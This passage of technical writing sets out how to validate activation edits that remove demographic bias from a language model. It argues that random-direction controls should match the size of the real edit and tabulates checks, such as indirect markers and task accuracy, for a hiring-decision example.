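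Removing a random direction is a weak control because most activations barely project onto it, so they barely change. *Beyond Bias Scores* gave its random directions the same length as the real one, but this has no effect because the edit rescales every direction to length 1 before removing the projection. A fairer control measures how far the real edit moves each activation, then moves it equally far in a random direction at the same layers and positions.

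| Check | What to test in the hiring example | Failure it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts | New names, résumés and jobs, with and without a company description | The edit works only on familiar wording |
| Indirect markers | Colleges, languages and clubs instead of names | The group still affects the answer through other clues |
| Other groups | Races, ages and combinations that the edit did not target | The bias moves to someone else |
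| Other outcomes | Salary estimates, written assessments and refusals | The bias persists outside the Yes-or-No answer |
| Task accuracy | Overall acceptance rate, and whether strong candidates still outscore weak ones | The model gives everyone the same answer or judges candidates poorly |
| Relevant uses of group information | Medical questions where sex matters, and complaints about discrimination | The model can no longer use the group when it should |
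| Random edit of equal size | Several random changes at the same layers and positions | Any disturbance of that size would have closed the gap |
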